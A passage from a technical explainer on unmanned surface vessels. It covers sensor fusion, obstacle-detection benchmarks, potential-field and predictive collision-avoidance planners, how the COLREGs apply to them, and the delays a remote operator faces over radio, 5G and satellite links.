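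NavEYE then merges the two positions, changing their weights with distance because radar error grows with distance while AIS error stays roughly constant. Under the usual rule, each source's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If σ is 10 metres for AIS and 5 metres for a nearby radar target, radar gets 80% of the weight. If the radar error is 40 metres for a distant target, radar's share falls to 6%.

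Finally, the system links these merged targets to objects in the camera image by bearing and distance. Distance estimates from a single camera are rough, and software that relies on bearing alone can confuse two ships in nearly the same direction.

Tracking software follows an object over time by predicting where it should appear next, often with a Kalman filter like the one used for the boat's own position. It then adds the nearest plausible detection to the object's track. A buoy can therefore stay on the map when a wave hides it for a second.

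Fusion catches some false AIS reports. If spoofing shifts a ship's reported position by 5 kilometres, the AIS report no longer matches the ship's radar echo, and the software lists an unnamed radar target and a separate AIS target with no echo. A shift of 50 metres is harder to catch because it can pass the matching test at long range. The merged position then follows the false AIS position, since radar has so little weight at that range.

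Heavy rain degrades cameras, lidar and X-band radar at the same time, so having several sensors gives less protection than one might expect. The sensors must also stay aligned. If vibration turns a camera by one degree, its line of sight shifts by almost 9 metres at a distance of 500 metres.

### Missed objects and false alarms

When the software misses an object, the boat holds its course and speed and raises no alarm, so nothing prompts the operator to look. A false detection causes a needless stop or turn, which wastes time and battery power on an empty lake and can confuse the crews of other vessels in traffic. Frequent false alarms also give operators a reason to ignore alarms.

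Designers have to trade missed objects against false alarms. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and lowering the cut-off score makes it find more real objects but also report more false ones. *Recall* (R) is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and *precision* (P) is the share of its reported objects that are real. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), combines the two into one number and treats them as equally important. They rarely are in collision avoidance, because missing a swimmer is far worse than stopping unnecessarily.

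Missing an object in one image may not matter if the system detects it in the next. If errors were independent and the chance of detection were 50% per image, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in a thousand. But a patch of glare or a run of low waves affects many images in succession, so long runs of misses are more likely than this. The system must detect objects reliably while the boat still has room to turn, and a score averaged over single images does not measure that.

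### Finding obstacles in camera images

Object detection draws a box around each object and gives it a category, such as "boat" or "buoy". Water segmentation labels every pixel, typically as water, sky or obstacle. Segmentation has an advantage for steering because it can label a floating refrigerator as an obstacle even if the training data included no refrigerators.

The main difficulty in detecting objects on the water is that water reflects things. A bridge's reflection looks like a bridge, and sun glitter looks like debris. Some systems use the boat's roll and pitch to estimate where the horizon should be. Others compare successive frames, because reflections flicker more than solid objects do. Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel and also separates individual objects.

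*LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) is a widely used test for detecting what is on the water, with more than 4,000 labelled images from lakes, rivers and seas. It has three background classes (water, sky and static obstacles such as piers) and eight classes of dynamic obstacle: boats and ships, buoys, row boats, swimmers, animals, paddle boards, floats and "other". The newest results come from five competitions that Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues ran between December 2025 and March 2026 and reported in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026).

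The LaRS competition uses a score called panoptic quality. It starts from intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area that they cover together. A prediction normally counts as a match when IoU exceeds 0.5. For each class,

PQ = (sum of IoU over the matches) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

where TP is the number of matches, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of missed objects. The overall score is the average over the 11 classes, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

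| System | Overall | Water, sky and static obstacles | Dynamic obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanSR (the organisers' reference) | 57.3 | 95.4 | 43.0 |
| M2F-DINOv3 (winner) | 53.5 | 95.8 | 37.7 |
| MaskDINOv3 (second) | 48.3 | 94.9 | 30.9 |

Separating water from sky and shore is close to a solved problem on these images, but finding and naming the objects in the water is not. PanSR's score of 43.0 gives each class equal weight, so rare animals count as much as boats. Calling a row boat a "boat" counts as both a miss and a false detection, although the right response might be the same. The score therefore doesn't mean that PanSR misses 57% of obstacles.

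Kiefer and colleagues found that detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous. In one crowded scene, even PanSR missed some of them. The winning system did better than PanSR at night and in rain, fog, glare and heavy reflections. Kiefer and colleagues attribute this advantage to pretraining on very large image collections.

A second competition tested software closer to what a small boat could use. The software had to process at least 30 images per second on a small onboard device, and it only had to label water, sky and obstacles. The winner, DSOS-Net, missed three in ten dynamic obstacles (69.7% recall), and more than a third of the obstacles it reported were false (62.6% precision). Another entry had a recall of 75.8%, but two out of three of its reports were false. DSOS-Net's average IoU over all the pixels was 93.8%, but this score is a poor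 measure of how well software detects small obstacles, because a swimmer who covers ten pixels hardly changes it.

### Small objects and night images

Kiefer and colleagues used images from German, British and Dutch waters for the thermal-camera competition. Of the labelled objects, 63.4% were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The median navigational object, a category separate from vessels, was about 8 by 19 pixels. The main score was average precision, which combines precision at many levels of recall, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

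The winner scored 0.49 on that measure and 0.83 when an IoU of 0.50 counted as a match. The second score is probably the better guide for a boat. If a box 8 pixels wide is 2 pixels too far to one side, its IoU falls to 0.6, even though the software has found the buoy and can give its direction. All the methods still did worse on small objects than on large ones.

The winning system needed two to three minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card, during which a boat at 10 knots travels 600 to 900 metres. The system had also trained on the unlabelled test images, which a boat entering new waters cannot do. The organisers' baseline processed about 32 images per second and scored 0.63 at the looser threshold, so a fast onboard system would probably score closer to that.

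Another competition supplied colour, thermal and lidar data and compared performance by day and at night. The winner's IoU for dynamic obstacles was 78.8% by day and 35.4% at night, while the second-placed system's fell from 70.3% to 7.4%. Darkness explains only part of this drop, because thermal cameras and lidar do not need daylight. The data probably contained much of the useful signal, but the software did not use it. Better training could therefore recover some of the loss.

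The organisers also tested whether software could match buoys in an image to their chart symbols, which could help detect errors in a boat's satellite position. The winner found 69% of the visible buoys, with a precision of 92%.

These scores may still overstate performance in bad weather. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that most public maritime datasets consist mainly of colour images taken in clear conditions, with few examples of dense fog.

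### Knowing what an object means

A detector with a perfect score on LaRS would still fail to recognize some hazards. A diver-down flag on a buoy means that people are under the water and the boat must stay well clear, but the detector can correctly label the object "buoy" and the software may then plan a route close to it. The detector can also correctly label a burning yacht "boat", but the heat, smoke and risk of explosion call for more distance than a boat normally needs. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation models on the bridge* that such hazards lie outside the training data of ordinary detectors, and that collision-avoidance software works mainly from geometry.

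Interpreting traffic also depends on context. Guan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WaterVideoQA* that to choose a manoeuvre, software must both detect a vessel ahead and recognise, for example, that the vessel is in a narrow channel and that the unmanned boat must give way. They wrote 3,673 questions about 3,029 video clips, ranging from what is visible to what will happen next and which rule applies. Three independent experts checked a sample of the answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.92 for perception and scene questions and 0.81 for questions about causes and rules. Even people therefore find causes and rules somewhat harder to settle, though the experts still agreed well.

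Software can go beyond a fixed list of categories in two ways. Open-vocabulary detectors accept a written description, so an operator can search for "orange fishing float" without retraining the system. *CANSURF* (2026), a study of floating debris, notes that many of these detectors need too much computing power for real-time use on small craft. Vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of images and text, can also describe a scene and explain why it is dangerous.

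Christensen and colleagues tested 2025 models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a fire, a diver-down flag, a person in the water or an improvised sign. They gave half the marks for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining its implications and a quarter for suggesting a sensible action. The best models scored 0.87 out of 1 but took 30 to 59 seconds per answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 and answered in under 6 seconds. A boat doing 10 knots travels about 30 metres in that time. Earlier detectors had no means of expressing "divers below". Christensen and colleagues used such a model to choose cautious manoeuvres while an operator took over.

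The worst-scoring quarter of answers mostly concerned small, inconspicuous hazards, a pattern hidden by the average. This quarter included 63.7% of all answers about diver flags and 30.4% of those about people in the water, but only 1.4% of those about fires. Some models mistook the diver flag for an ordinary buoy. Others advised the boat to slow down and keep clear without having noticed the hazard, advice that sounds competent and could mislead an operator.

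Every scene contained a hazard, so the test could not measure how often a model raises a false alarm. The judge was also a language model, from the same company as the top scorers, although it was not shown which model had written each answer. Newer models probably score higher, but the pattern of failures makes sense for any model because a flag that covers a few pixels is hard to read.

Vision-language models also have trouble with charts. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with freely downloadable weights on 77,312 questions about pictures of American electronic charts. The models were poor at recognising precise symbols and working out spatial relations. They judged the importance of chart changes better when the researchers supplied the relevant facts, so part of the problem was reading the picture rather than applying the rules. A boat can avoid much of this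 difficulty by taking the symbols and positions directly from the electronic chart's database. The researchers did not test the strongest closed models.

### Limits that better software cannot remove

Fog adds scattered light to an image and weakens the light from the object. The standard model that Liu and colleagues describe is

g = ft + A(1 − t)

where g is the recorded brightness, f the brightness of the object in clear air, A the brightness of the fog and t the fraction of light that gets through. In uniform fog, t falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is 200 metres, meaning that contrast falls to 5% at that distance, it falls to 0.25% at 400 metres. An ordinary camera records 256 levels of brightness, about 0.4% apart, so a black hull against white fog differs by less than one level. Enhancement software can amplify a faint outline, but it cannot restore an outline that the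 camera never recorded. Radar may still detect the ship, which makes this a limit on cameras and not on the whole boat.

Waves can hide objects from all the sensors on a low boat. Suppose a camera is 2 metres above the water and a swimmer's head rises 30 cm above it, 100 metres away. Ten metres in front of the swimmer, the line of sight is only 47 cm above the average water level, so a half-metre crest there blocks it. A laser or radar beam from the same height hits the same crest. Mounting the sensors at 10 metres would raise the line of sight at that point to about 1.3 metres, but a small boat cannot carry such a tall mast. A drone overhead, like the one that guided a boat off Yas Island, can look down over the crests.

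A diver or net below the surface may produce no usable signal on any of these sensors. Software can infer the diver from a flag, or the net from a row of floats, but only if those markers are present and visible. A remote operator watching the boat's video has the same limits, so has to slow the boat down or keep it out of the area.

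## Choosing a manoeuvre among obstacles and other vessels

Once the software has a map of obstacles and a set of tracks, it must choose a course and speed. Small boats commonly do this with a simple method whose weaknesses explain many of the takeovers reported to Peng and colleagues. Newer planners simulate the encounter ahead of time and avoid most of these failures. Near other vessels, however, they must also follow the COLREGs, which rely heavily on human judgement.

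### Steering by attraction and repulsion

In an artificial potential field, the software calculates an imaginary force that pulls the boat towards its goal and another that pushes it away from each obstacle. It adds the forces together and steers in the direction of the total:

F_total = F_att + F_rep

Peng and colleagues print this formula with the attractive force twice and no repulsive force, evidently by mistake. Song, Hao and Su (2020), in *Path planning for unmanned surface vehicle based on predictive artificial potential field*, give the usual expressions. With s as the distance to the goal, the attraction is

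F_att = k_a s₀ when s > s₀, and k_a s when s ≤ s₀

It is therefore constant far from the goal and fades as the boat arrives. With d as the distance to the nearest point of an obstacle, the repulsion in its basic form is

F_rep = k_r (1/d − 1/d₀)/d² when d ≤ d₀, and zero when d > d₀

The designer chooses the strengths k_a and k_r and the range d₀. The method is fast because it uses only current distances and never searches the whole map.

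Suppose the goal lies straight behind a floating barrier. Let the attraction be a constant 1, k_r be 200 and d₀ be 20 metres. The boat stops where the two forces cancel:

200(1/d − 1/20)/d² = 1

This gives d ≈ 5.3 metres. The repulsion is only 0.1 at 10 metres, so the boat keeps approaching, but it would be 6.3 at 3 metres, so the boat stops before it gets that close. Engineers call such a stopping point a local minimum.

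Whether the boat stays there depends on the obstacle's shape. In front of a round buoy, a small sideways push from a wave is enough to free the boat, because the repulsion then points partly sideways and drives it further round. In front of a long, straight barrier, the repulsion points directly away from the barrier wherever the boat is, and the attraction draws the boat back to the same spot. *Control Strategies for Mobile Robot With Obstacle Avoidance* (2013) describes the same dead end inside a U-shaped obstacle.

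A goal close to an obstacle can be unreachable for a similar reason. With these settings, a boat could not reach a sampling point 3 metres in front of a pier. Song and colleagues multiply the repulsion by a power of the boat's distance to the goal, so the repulsion fades as the boat approaches.

### The takeovers that operators reported

Peng and colleagues list 9 instances of trouble with floating debris, 7 with fast craft and 3 in narrow channels. They label the fast craft "high-speed USVs", but the example their interviewees gave was a water-skier. Like the rest of the interview evidence, these counts do not show how often such trouble occurs.

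In patchy weed, boats sometimes circled until someone took over. Song and colleagues explain this kind of oscillation. An obstacle pushes the boat away within a range d₀, but as soon as the boat leaves that range, it turns back towards the goal and enters again. Scattered clumps of weed create many places where this can happen. In their simulations, limiting how sharply the boat could turn at each step smoothed the path but made the trip 5% longer. Their full method also adjusts speed and reacts to obstacles in advance, and in simulation it escaped from concave obstacles.

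One solution architect said that the software treats floating branches as impassable walls, although experienced operators know that a boat can push through them at reduced speed. The potential field gives every obstacle the same k_r and d₀, so a patch of branches stops the boat as a concrete pier would. With k_r cut from 200 to 20, the boat in the example still stops, 2.6 metres from the barrier instead of 5.3, because the repulsive force grows without limit as d approaches zero. The software needs a separate rule for soft obstacles, such as a speed limit inside the patch and a small penalty for entering it.

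Peng and colleagues blame this rigidity more on the lack of such rules than on perception. That is only partly convincing, because the software would first have to tell loose branches from a fishing net that could wrap around the propeller, and current detectors are poor at identifying small objects on the water. Until they improve, it is reasonable for the software to stop and ask the operator about a patch it cannot identify.

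The main problem with fast craft is how little time they leave to react. Interviewees said that water-skiers appear suddenly within a 15-metre detection zone. A skier at 50 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in about a second, which is too short for any planner to do much. The basic formula also ignores speed, so a skier heading for the boat repels it no more strongly than a moored dinghy at the same distance. An operator on the bank can help mainly by noticing the skier long before the boat's sensors do.

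In a narrow gap, the repulsion from both sides adds up. With the settings above and two bridge piers 8 metres apart, the combined backward force on an approaching boat peaks at about 1.6, more than the attraction of 1, so the boat stops. With the piers 10 metres apart, the force peaks at 0.74 and the boat gets through. A boat one metre wide would fit easily through either gap. The three reported instances involved channels less than 1.5 times the width of the boat, where even a skilled driver has little room. Reducing the repulsion to let boats through such gaps also lets them pass closer to swimmers.

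Researchers have known about these weaknesses for decades. *The Review Unmanned Surface Vehicle Path Planning* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes potential fields as widely used but prone to getting stuck in this way. The takeovers are therefore good evidence about working boats with simple software, but weak evidence about what a better planner could do on the same water.

Offshore, teams can avoid much of the problem by taking wide detours. One nearshore interviewee said he would rather add 1.8 kilometres to a route than pass within 50 metres of another vessel, but a river 30 metres wide would leave no room for such a detour.

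### Simulating the options first

In model predictive control, the software uses a model of the boat to predict what different commands would do, and then carries out the best one. Christensen and colleagues describe a version common in collision avoidance, scenario-based model predictive control, which compares a limited list of manoeuvres. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The software takes the current tracks of nearby vessels and predicts where each will go, often by assuming that it holds its course and speed.
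2. It lists candidate manoeuvres. For example, 13 courses from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard, each at full speed, half speed and stop, make 39 candidates.
3. It simulates the boat's path under each candidate, using an equation of motion so that turns take a realistic time.
4. It gives each path a cost, J = risk + rule penalty + effort. Risk rises when the boat passes close to something, the rule penalty applies to manoeuvres that break the COLREGs, and effort covers changes of course and speed.
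5. It starts the cheapest manoeuvre, and after a few seconds it repeats the whole cycle with new tracks.

Suppose another vessel approaches from starboard, so the USV must give way. Holding course might carry a penalty of 100, all for risk. A 30-degree turn to port, passing ahead of the other vessel, might carry penalties of 5 for risk, 40 for breaking the rules and 6 for effort, a total of 51. A 30-degree turn to starboard, passing behind it, might carry 5 for risk and 6 for effort, a total of 11, so the software chooses that turn. If there is a reef to starboard, the risk penalty for that turn rises to 100 and the software chooses the turn to port instead.

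This method handles the floating barrier that the potential field could not, provided that the simulation runs far enough ahead to show the benefit of going round the end. Otherwise, every detour appears useless and the boat can still get stuck.

Other planners work directly with velocities. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that calculates all the velocities that would lead to a collision with each nearby vessel if that vessel held its course and speed. The planner enlarges this set to allow for errors in the other vessel's measured position and speed. The COLREGs then determine which side of the set the ship's new velocity must lie on, and the planner picks the permitted velocity nearest to the ship's preferred velocity. It covers shallow areas with circles and treats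 them as fixed obstacles. If no velocity is permitted, it stops the ship.

Liu and colleagues report that researchers have also used trial and error in simulation to train neural networks to choose manoeuvres. Patil and colleagues object that such networks need a lot of training data and that it is hard to inspect how they choose a manoeuvre.

### Rules that resist coding

NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) reprints the COLREGs, some of which are easy to turn into code. Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind that vessel's beam, and it must keep clear. Under Rule 14, two motor vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard and pass port to port. Under Rule 15, the vessel giving way in a crossing should avoid passing ahead of the other "if the circumstances of the case admit". That phrase recurs throughout the rules, and programmers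 have to replace it with specific conditions.

Rule 2 is the hardest to code. It holds owners and crews responsible for neglecting any precaution "required by the ordinary practice of seamen", and permits departing from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. No list of these precautions exists. For example, a good mariner gives extra room to a dinghy whose crew is visibly struggling with the sail, although no other rule mentions struggling crews. Lieutenant James Meyers, writing in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Uncharted Waters* (2022), thinks this rule could become "a bit of a Turing Test", a test of whether the software decides as a person would. Cautious defaults can reasonably cover some of Rule 2, but the software's designers can't show that they have anticipated every situation.

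Rule 8 requires action to avoid a collision to be positive and "made in ample time", and Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action. Neither gives a distance or an angle. Two hundred metres is generous in a canal but dangerously close for two tankers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that the rules are hard to code partly because terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definitions. The review also describes attempts to grade the need for action from distance, speed and manoeuvrability, with outputs such as "slightly adjust" and "strongly avoid". These grades are useful, but someone still has to set the threshold for each one.

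Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should also be large enough for the other vessel to notice, and a series of small changes is discouraged. A planner that recalculates every few seconds tends to produce such a series, turning 4 degrees, then 3 more, then 5. Designers can prevent this by penalising the planner for abandoning its current manoeuvre and by removing small turns from its options. Meyers argues that early and obvious action should take priority over the most efficient path. This is right in traffic, because the other crew can judge what the boat will do only from its movements.

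Under Rule 17, the duties of the stand-on vessel, the one that does not have to give way, change during the encounter. At first it must keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action. It must manoeuvre when the two are so close that the other vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The software therefore needs to estimate what the other crew is doing and how quickly their vessel can turn. A launch may take a few seconds to turn and a loaded cargo ship several minutes, but AIS does not broadcast turning ability.

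The manoeuvring rules also describe encounters between two vessels. In traffic, a USV may have to hold its course for one vessel and give way to another at the same time, in which case the planner has to weigh breaking one rule against breaking the other.

### A crossing in which the other boat does not give way

Suppose a USV is heading north at 10 knots and a motorboat is heading east at 10 knots. Each is one nautical mile from the point where their tracks cross. The motorboat has the USV on its starboard side, so it must give way and the USV must stand on.

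Planners usually measure the danger by the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). With p as the other vessel's position relative to the USV and w as its relative velocity,

TCPA = −(p·w)/|w|² and DCPA = |p + w × TCPA|

The boats are 2.6 kilometres apart, with a TCPA of 6 minutes and a DCPA of zero, so they will collide if neither changes course or speed. A planner based only on risk would turn the USV at once, which would break Rule 17 and could confuse a motorboat crew who were about to turn themselves. The software therefore adds a penalty for manoeuvring as the stand-on vessel. As the boats approach, the risk rises until it outweighs this penalty, so when the USV acts depends largely on two numbers that a designer chose.

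After 3 minutes the motorboat has taken no action and is 1.3 kilometres away. The USV may now act, and an operator could also call the other boat by radio. The table shows how close the boats would come if the motorboat held its course, and how close they would come if it turned 45 degrees to starboard at the same moment as the USV acted. For simplicity, all turns and stops are treated as instantaneous.

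| USV's action | Motorboat holds its course | Motorboat turns 45° to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 m | 500 m |
| Stop | 930 m | 0 m |
| Turn 45° to port | 500 m | 0 m |
| Turn 45° to starboard | 500 m | 930 m |
| Turn 90° to starboard | 1,310 m | 1,210 m |

A turn to port is safe only if the motorboat's crew continue to do nothing. If they belatedly turn to starboard, the two boats meet head-on. This is why Rule 17 says that a vessel acting in this situation should, if circumstances allow, not turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. Stopping can also be dangerous if the other crew act. A crew trying to pass behind a moving boat steer roughly towards its current position, so if it stops, it stays in their path. Patil and colleagues' planner stops the boat when no other option remains, which is sensible in an overcrowded situation, but a designer should not assume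 that a stationary boat is always safe.

The 90-degree turn to starboard is the best choice because it works well in both cases. The USV ends up running parallel to the motorboat and can slow down to let it go ahead. A planner that assumes the motorboat will hold its course would also pick this turn if it gave a high weight to distance. If it treated 500 metres as ample, only the rule penalty would separate the 45-degree turns to port and starboard. Testing each manoeuvre against several possible responses from the motorboat would show how those two turns differ.

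Waiting makes every option worse. With one minute left, all the distances in the table shrink to a third, and the real distances would be shorter still because boats need time to turn. The 45-degree turn to starboard would then leave at most 170 metres between the vessels if the motorboat still held its course.

### Trials in simulation and on the water

*The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) reports sea trials of a predictive planner that tracked other vessels by radar. In two of them, a vessel approached from starboard on a collision course, so the test boat had to give way. It avoided a collision both times, but only once by passing behind the other vessel, as Rule 15 prefers. The other time, it turned to port and crossed ahead. In a different run, the radar failed to detect the target after an abrupt change of course, which left a large error in the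 estimated course. A planner using such an estimate may choose the wrong manoeuvre even if its designers coded the rules well.

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) uses three simulated scenarios to test harder cases. One has five moving vessels, including one that ignores its duty to give way, and later puts the boat in head-on, give-way and stand-on situations at once. In another, two vessels suddenly make dangerous manoeuvres nearby, and the software switches to an emergency state. Simulation is the right first test for such cases because staging them with real ships would be dangerous, but three scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate.

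*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison. Its planner works like the scenario-based method but simulates at least 1,000 sequences of thruster commands, most of them random variations on the previous plan. It always includes four standard options (brake, go slowly, go fast and head for the goal), so the boat can switch quickly from crossing first to giving way. It also plans for the other vessels, assuming that they too will try to avoid a collision and follow the rules.

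The team simulated encounters on maps of real Amsterdam canals. They compared this planner with a version that assumed the other vessel would hold its course, and with an older planner designed for the same canals. The table gives the results of 100 runs for each type of encounter, and counts violations only in successful runs. In a deadlock, the boats block each other and stop making progress.

| Planner | Encounter | Successes | Deadlocks | Collisions | Rule violations |
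|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner, no communication | Head-on | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New planner, no communication | Crossing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes others hold course | Head-on | 92 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| Assumes others hold course | Crossing | 98 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Older planner | Head-on | 52 | 37 | 11 | 4 |
| Older planner | Crossing | 74 | 23 | 3 | 38 |

The older planner's deadlocks are much like the boat's stall at the floating barrier. Trevisan and colleagues explain that the planner turned the traffic rules into a smooth cost, which pushed the vessels apart like a repulsive force and left them stuck in narrow canals. It also had to simplify the shape of the free water, which left it less room. The new planner applies a fixed penalty only when a path breaks a rule.

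The poor results in the middle rows come from the usual assumption that other vessels hold their course. In a quarter of the head-on runs, both boats turned to port instead of starboard. In most crossings, the boat with right of way slowed down and the other went first. The same assumption led to deadlocks or collisions in 18 of 60 four-vessel runs. The new planner, in its different versions, completed all 180 of its four-vessel runs, with three rule violations.

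Trevisan and colleagues then ran ten head-on and ten crossing encounters outdoors with two 90 cm boats, and recorded no collisions or violations. This is good evidence that the planner runs in real time on a small onboard computer and tolerates some wind, waves and positioning error, but weaker evidence about safety in traffic. A planner with a true failure rate of 14% would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. The boats travelled at no more than 0.3 metres per second and could move sideways. They sent each other their positions over WiFi, so the trial did not test detection. The planning horizon was only 10 seconds, which suits a canal but is far too short for the crossing at 10 knots.

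Both boats also ran the same software, so each planner was correct to assume that the other boat had the same goals and rules. A tired skipper or a hired pedal boat would be a harder test. In the team's earlier work, the planner stopped its boat when a human-piloted vessel disregarded the rules, and continued once that vessel had passed. More vessels also slow the calculation. On a modern laptop processor, it took an average of 81 milliseconds for two vessels and 212 for five, but the boats need a new plan every 100 milliseconds.

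### What a claim of compliance proves

A vendor that calls its software COLREGs-compliant may mean that it handles head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters in simulation, or that it has avoided real ships for years. Without an agreed test, the claim shows only that the software met the vendor's own criteria in encounters the vendor chose. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* says that checking whether algorithms apply the rules reliably is a major safety challenge. It also cites an analysis of 513 collisions that found breaches of the COLREGs to be the largest contributing factor. Software that followed the rules more consistently than crews do could therefore prevent many accidents, so a reliable test would be useful.

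The trials show how much a judgement of compliance depends on the criteria used. Trevisan and colleagues coded two rules, keeping to starboard when meeting head-on and giving way to starboard when crossing. Their planner applied these rules within 6 metres in the simulations and within 12 metres on the water. They state these distances, but a brochure that reported "no rule violations" would probably omit them. The 2019 boat that crossed ahead of another vessel is harder to judge, because one examiner might fail it under Rule 15 while another might accept that circumstances did not allow it to pass behind.

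Meyers writes that autonomous vessels "cannot, by definition, meet COLREGS" as they stood in 2022, largely because the rules assume people aboard, for example as lookouts. Good manoeuvring software would not resolve this legal objection, so a claim that a vessel complies with Rules 13 to 17 does not establish that it complies with the COLREGs as a whole.

Patil and colleagues based their simulations on the Imazu problems, a published set of ship encounters, so other teams can compare their planners on the same cases. But developers can also tune their software to those cases, so a convincing test would add encounters they had not seen. A buyer should ask how many test encounters involved a give-way vessel that held its course, whether the boat tracked that vessel with its own sensors, and how far away the vessel was when the boat acted.

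## What a remote operator can see and control from a distance

When the software stops the boat in front of a patch of weed or misjudges a crossing, the operator has to steer from a picture that is out of date, and the boat then takes time to respond to each command. The two delays can add up to about half a second on a good link and to two seconds or more on a congested one. The picture also leaves out much of what a person aboard would see, hear and feel.

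### From camera to rudder

Smirnov and Tomforde (2024), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Data Transmission in 5G Networks*, traced the video from Wavelab, a remotely controlled test ferry in Kiel, Germany. With a command added at the end, the signal goes through these steps:

1. A camera sends images to a computer on the ferry. They arrive at uneven intervals, so the computer holds them briefly in a buffer and releases them at a steady rate. The software's default was 2 seconds. The team cut this to 100 milliseconds (ms), because values near zero made the picture wobble.
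2. A graphics card compresses each image in about a millisecond.
3. The images wait up to 10 ms in a second buffer and then cross the mobile network in 30 to 40 ms.
4. A computer on shore buffers the images again, decompresses them and displays them.
5. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves the control.
6. The command crosses the network, the motors or rudder respond, and the hull begins to turn.

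The first three steps take about 150 ms, mostly because of a buffer whose length the designers chose. The network is also a minor part of the delay in remotely driven cars. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports an average of 193 ms from camera to screen and 306 ms from the driver's hand to the wheels, about 270 ms of which it attributes to the steering controller and mechanism. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) reports a median delay from hand to wheels of 875 ms over Wi-Fi and 931 ms over 5G in another car, again mostly because of the mechanism. A boat's hull also responds slowly, which adds to the delay.

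### Delays on radio, mobile and satellite links

Local radio is usually the quickest link. In a drone test that *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023) cites, commands took 88 ms over Wi-Fi, 103 ms over 5G and 138 ms over 4G. Local radio can also carry more data. For its research boat, *aColor* (2020) reports 400 megabits per second (Mbps) over a directional Wi-Fi link and 100 Mbps over 4G, which was kept as a backup. But local radio has a limited range. The handheld controllers that Peng and colleagues saw had a range of 1 or 2 kilometres.

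For longer distances, *FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) compared two 5G networks with Starlink's low-orbit satellites over four months aboard Wavelab. *A Practical Comparison of GEO and LEO Satellite Communication Systems* (Hegarty, Omerdic and colleagues, 2023) tested a geostationary satellite from a ship off the Irish coast. The table gives a message's round-trip time.

| Link | Typical round trip | One in a hundred took longer than |
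|---|---|---|
| 5G, Deutsche Telekom, ship moving | 38 ms | 450 ms |
| 5G, Vodafone, ship moving | 41 ms | 1,376 ms |
| Starlink, ship moving | 46 ms | 82 ms |
| Geostationary satellite, single test | 627 ms | Not measured |

Most of the geostationary delay is signal travel time, which software cannot shorten. The satellite is 35,786 kilometres up, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down, and a reply takes at least as long again.

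5G and Starlink have similar typical delays, but an operator also has to cope with the slowest messages. On the 5G networks, these took longest far from the base stations. In port, the slowest 1% took more than 118 ms on one 5G network and 185 ms on the other, close to Starlink's 107 ms. A boat that carries both could use 5G near the quay and Starlink further out.

Commands can take longer than these network tests suggest. In remote-control trials by the German Aerospace Center, requests took an average of about 280 ms over one company's 5G network and 625 ms over another's 4G network (Bokern, 2025).

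### Steering with a delay

The distance a boat travels during a delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. During a one-second delay, a boat travels about 15 metres at 30 knots and 5 metres at 10 knots. The slow pipe inspection boat, 2 metres from the bank, travels 50 centimetres in that time.

Delay also makes people oversteer. Suppose a boat is turning at 10 degrees per second and the operator centres the stick when the screen shows the right heading. With a total delay of half a second, the boat turns another 5 degrees before the command takes effect. The operator steers back, overshoots again, and the boat weaves. Operators often compensate by making a small movement and waiting to see the result, which is slow. In *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Handling Latency in Remote Crane Operation* (Fahlén, Sitompul and Lindell, 2023), 20 people stacked ten containers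 with a simulated port crane. A delay of 500 ms lengthened the job by 35%, and 800 ms by 57%. The paper also cites research in which remote car drivers began to stray from their path at about 300 ms.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to ships, which turn much more slowly. In a sea trial described in *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017), a control system that allowed for the delay changed a ship's course by 20 degrees within a minute and overshot by less than 5%. At that rate, a ship turns only a third of a degree during each extra second of delay. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship's Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* describes simulations of a 172-metre cargo ship in which the average delay that led to a collision ranged from 12 seconds to more than 12 minutes, depending on speed. A half-second delay that would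 be a serious problem for a fast launch near a pier is therefore trivial for a cargo ship in open water.

### Field of view, compression and bandwidth

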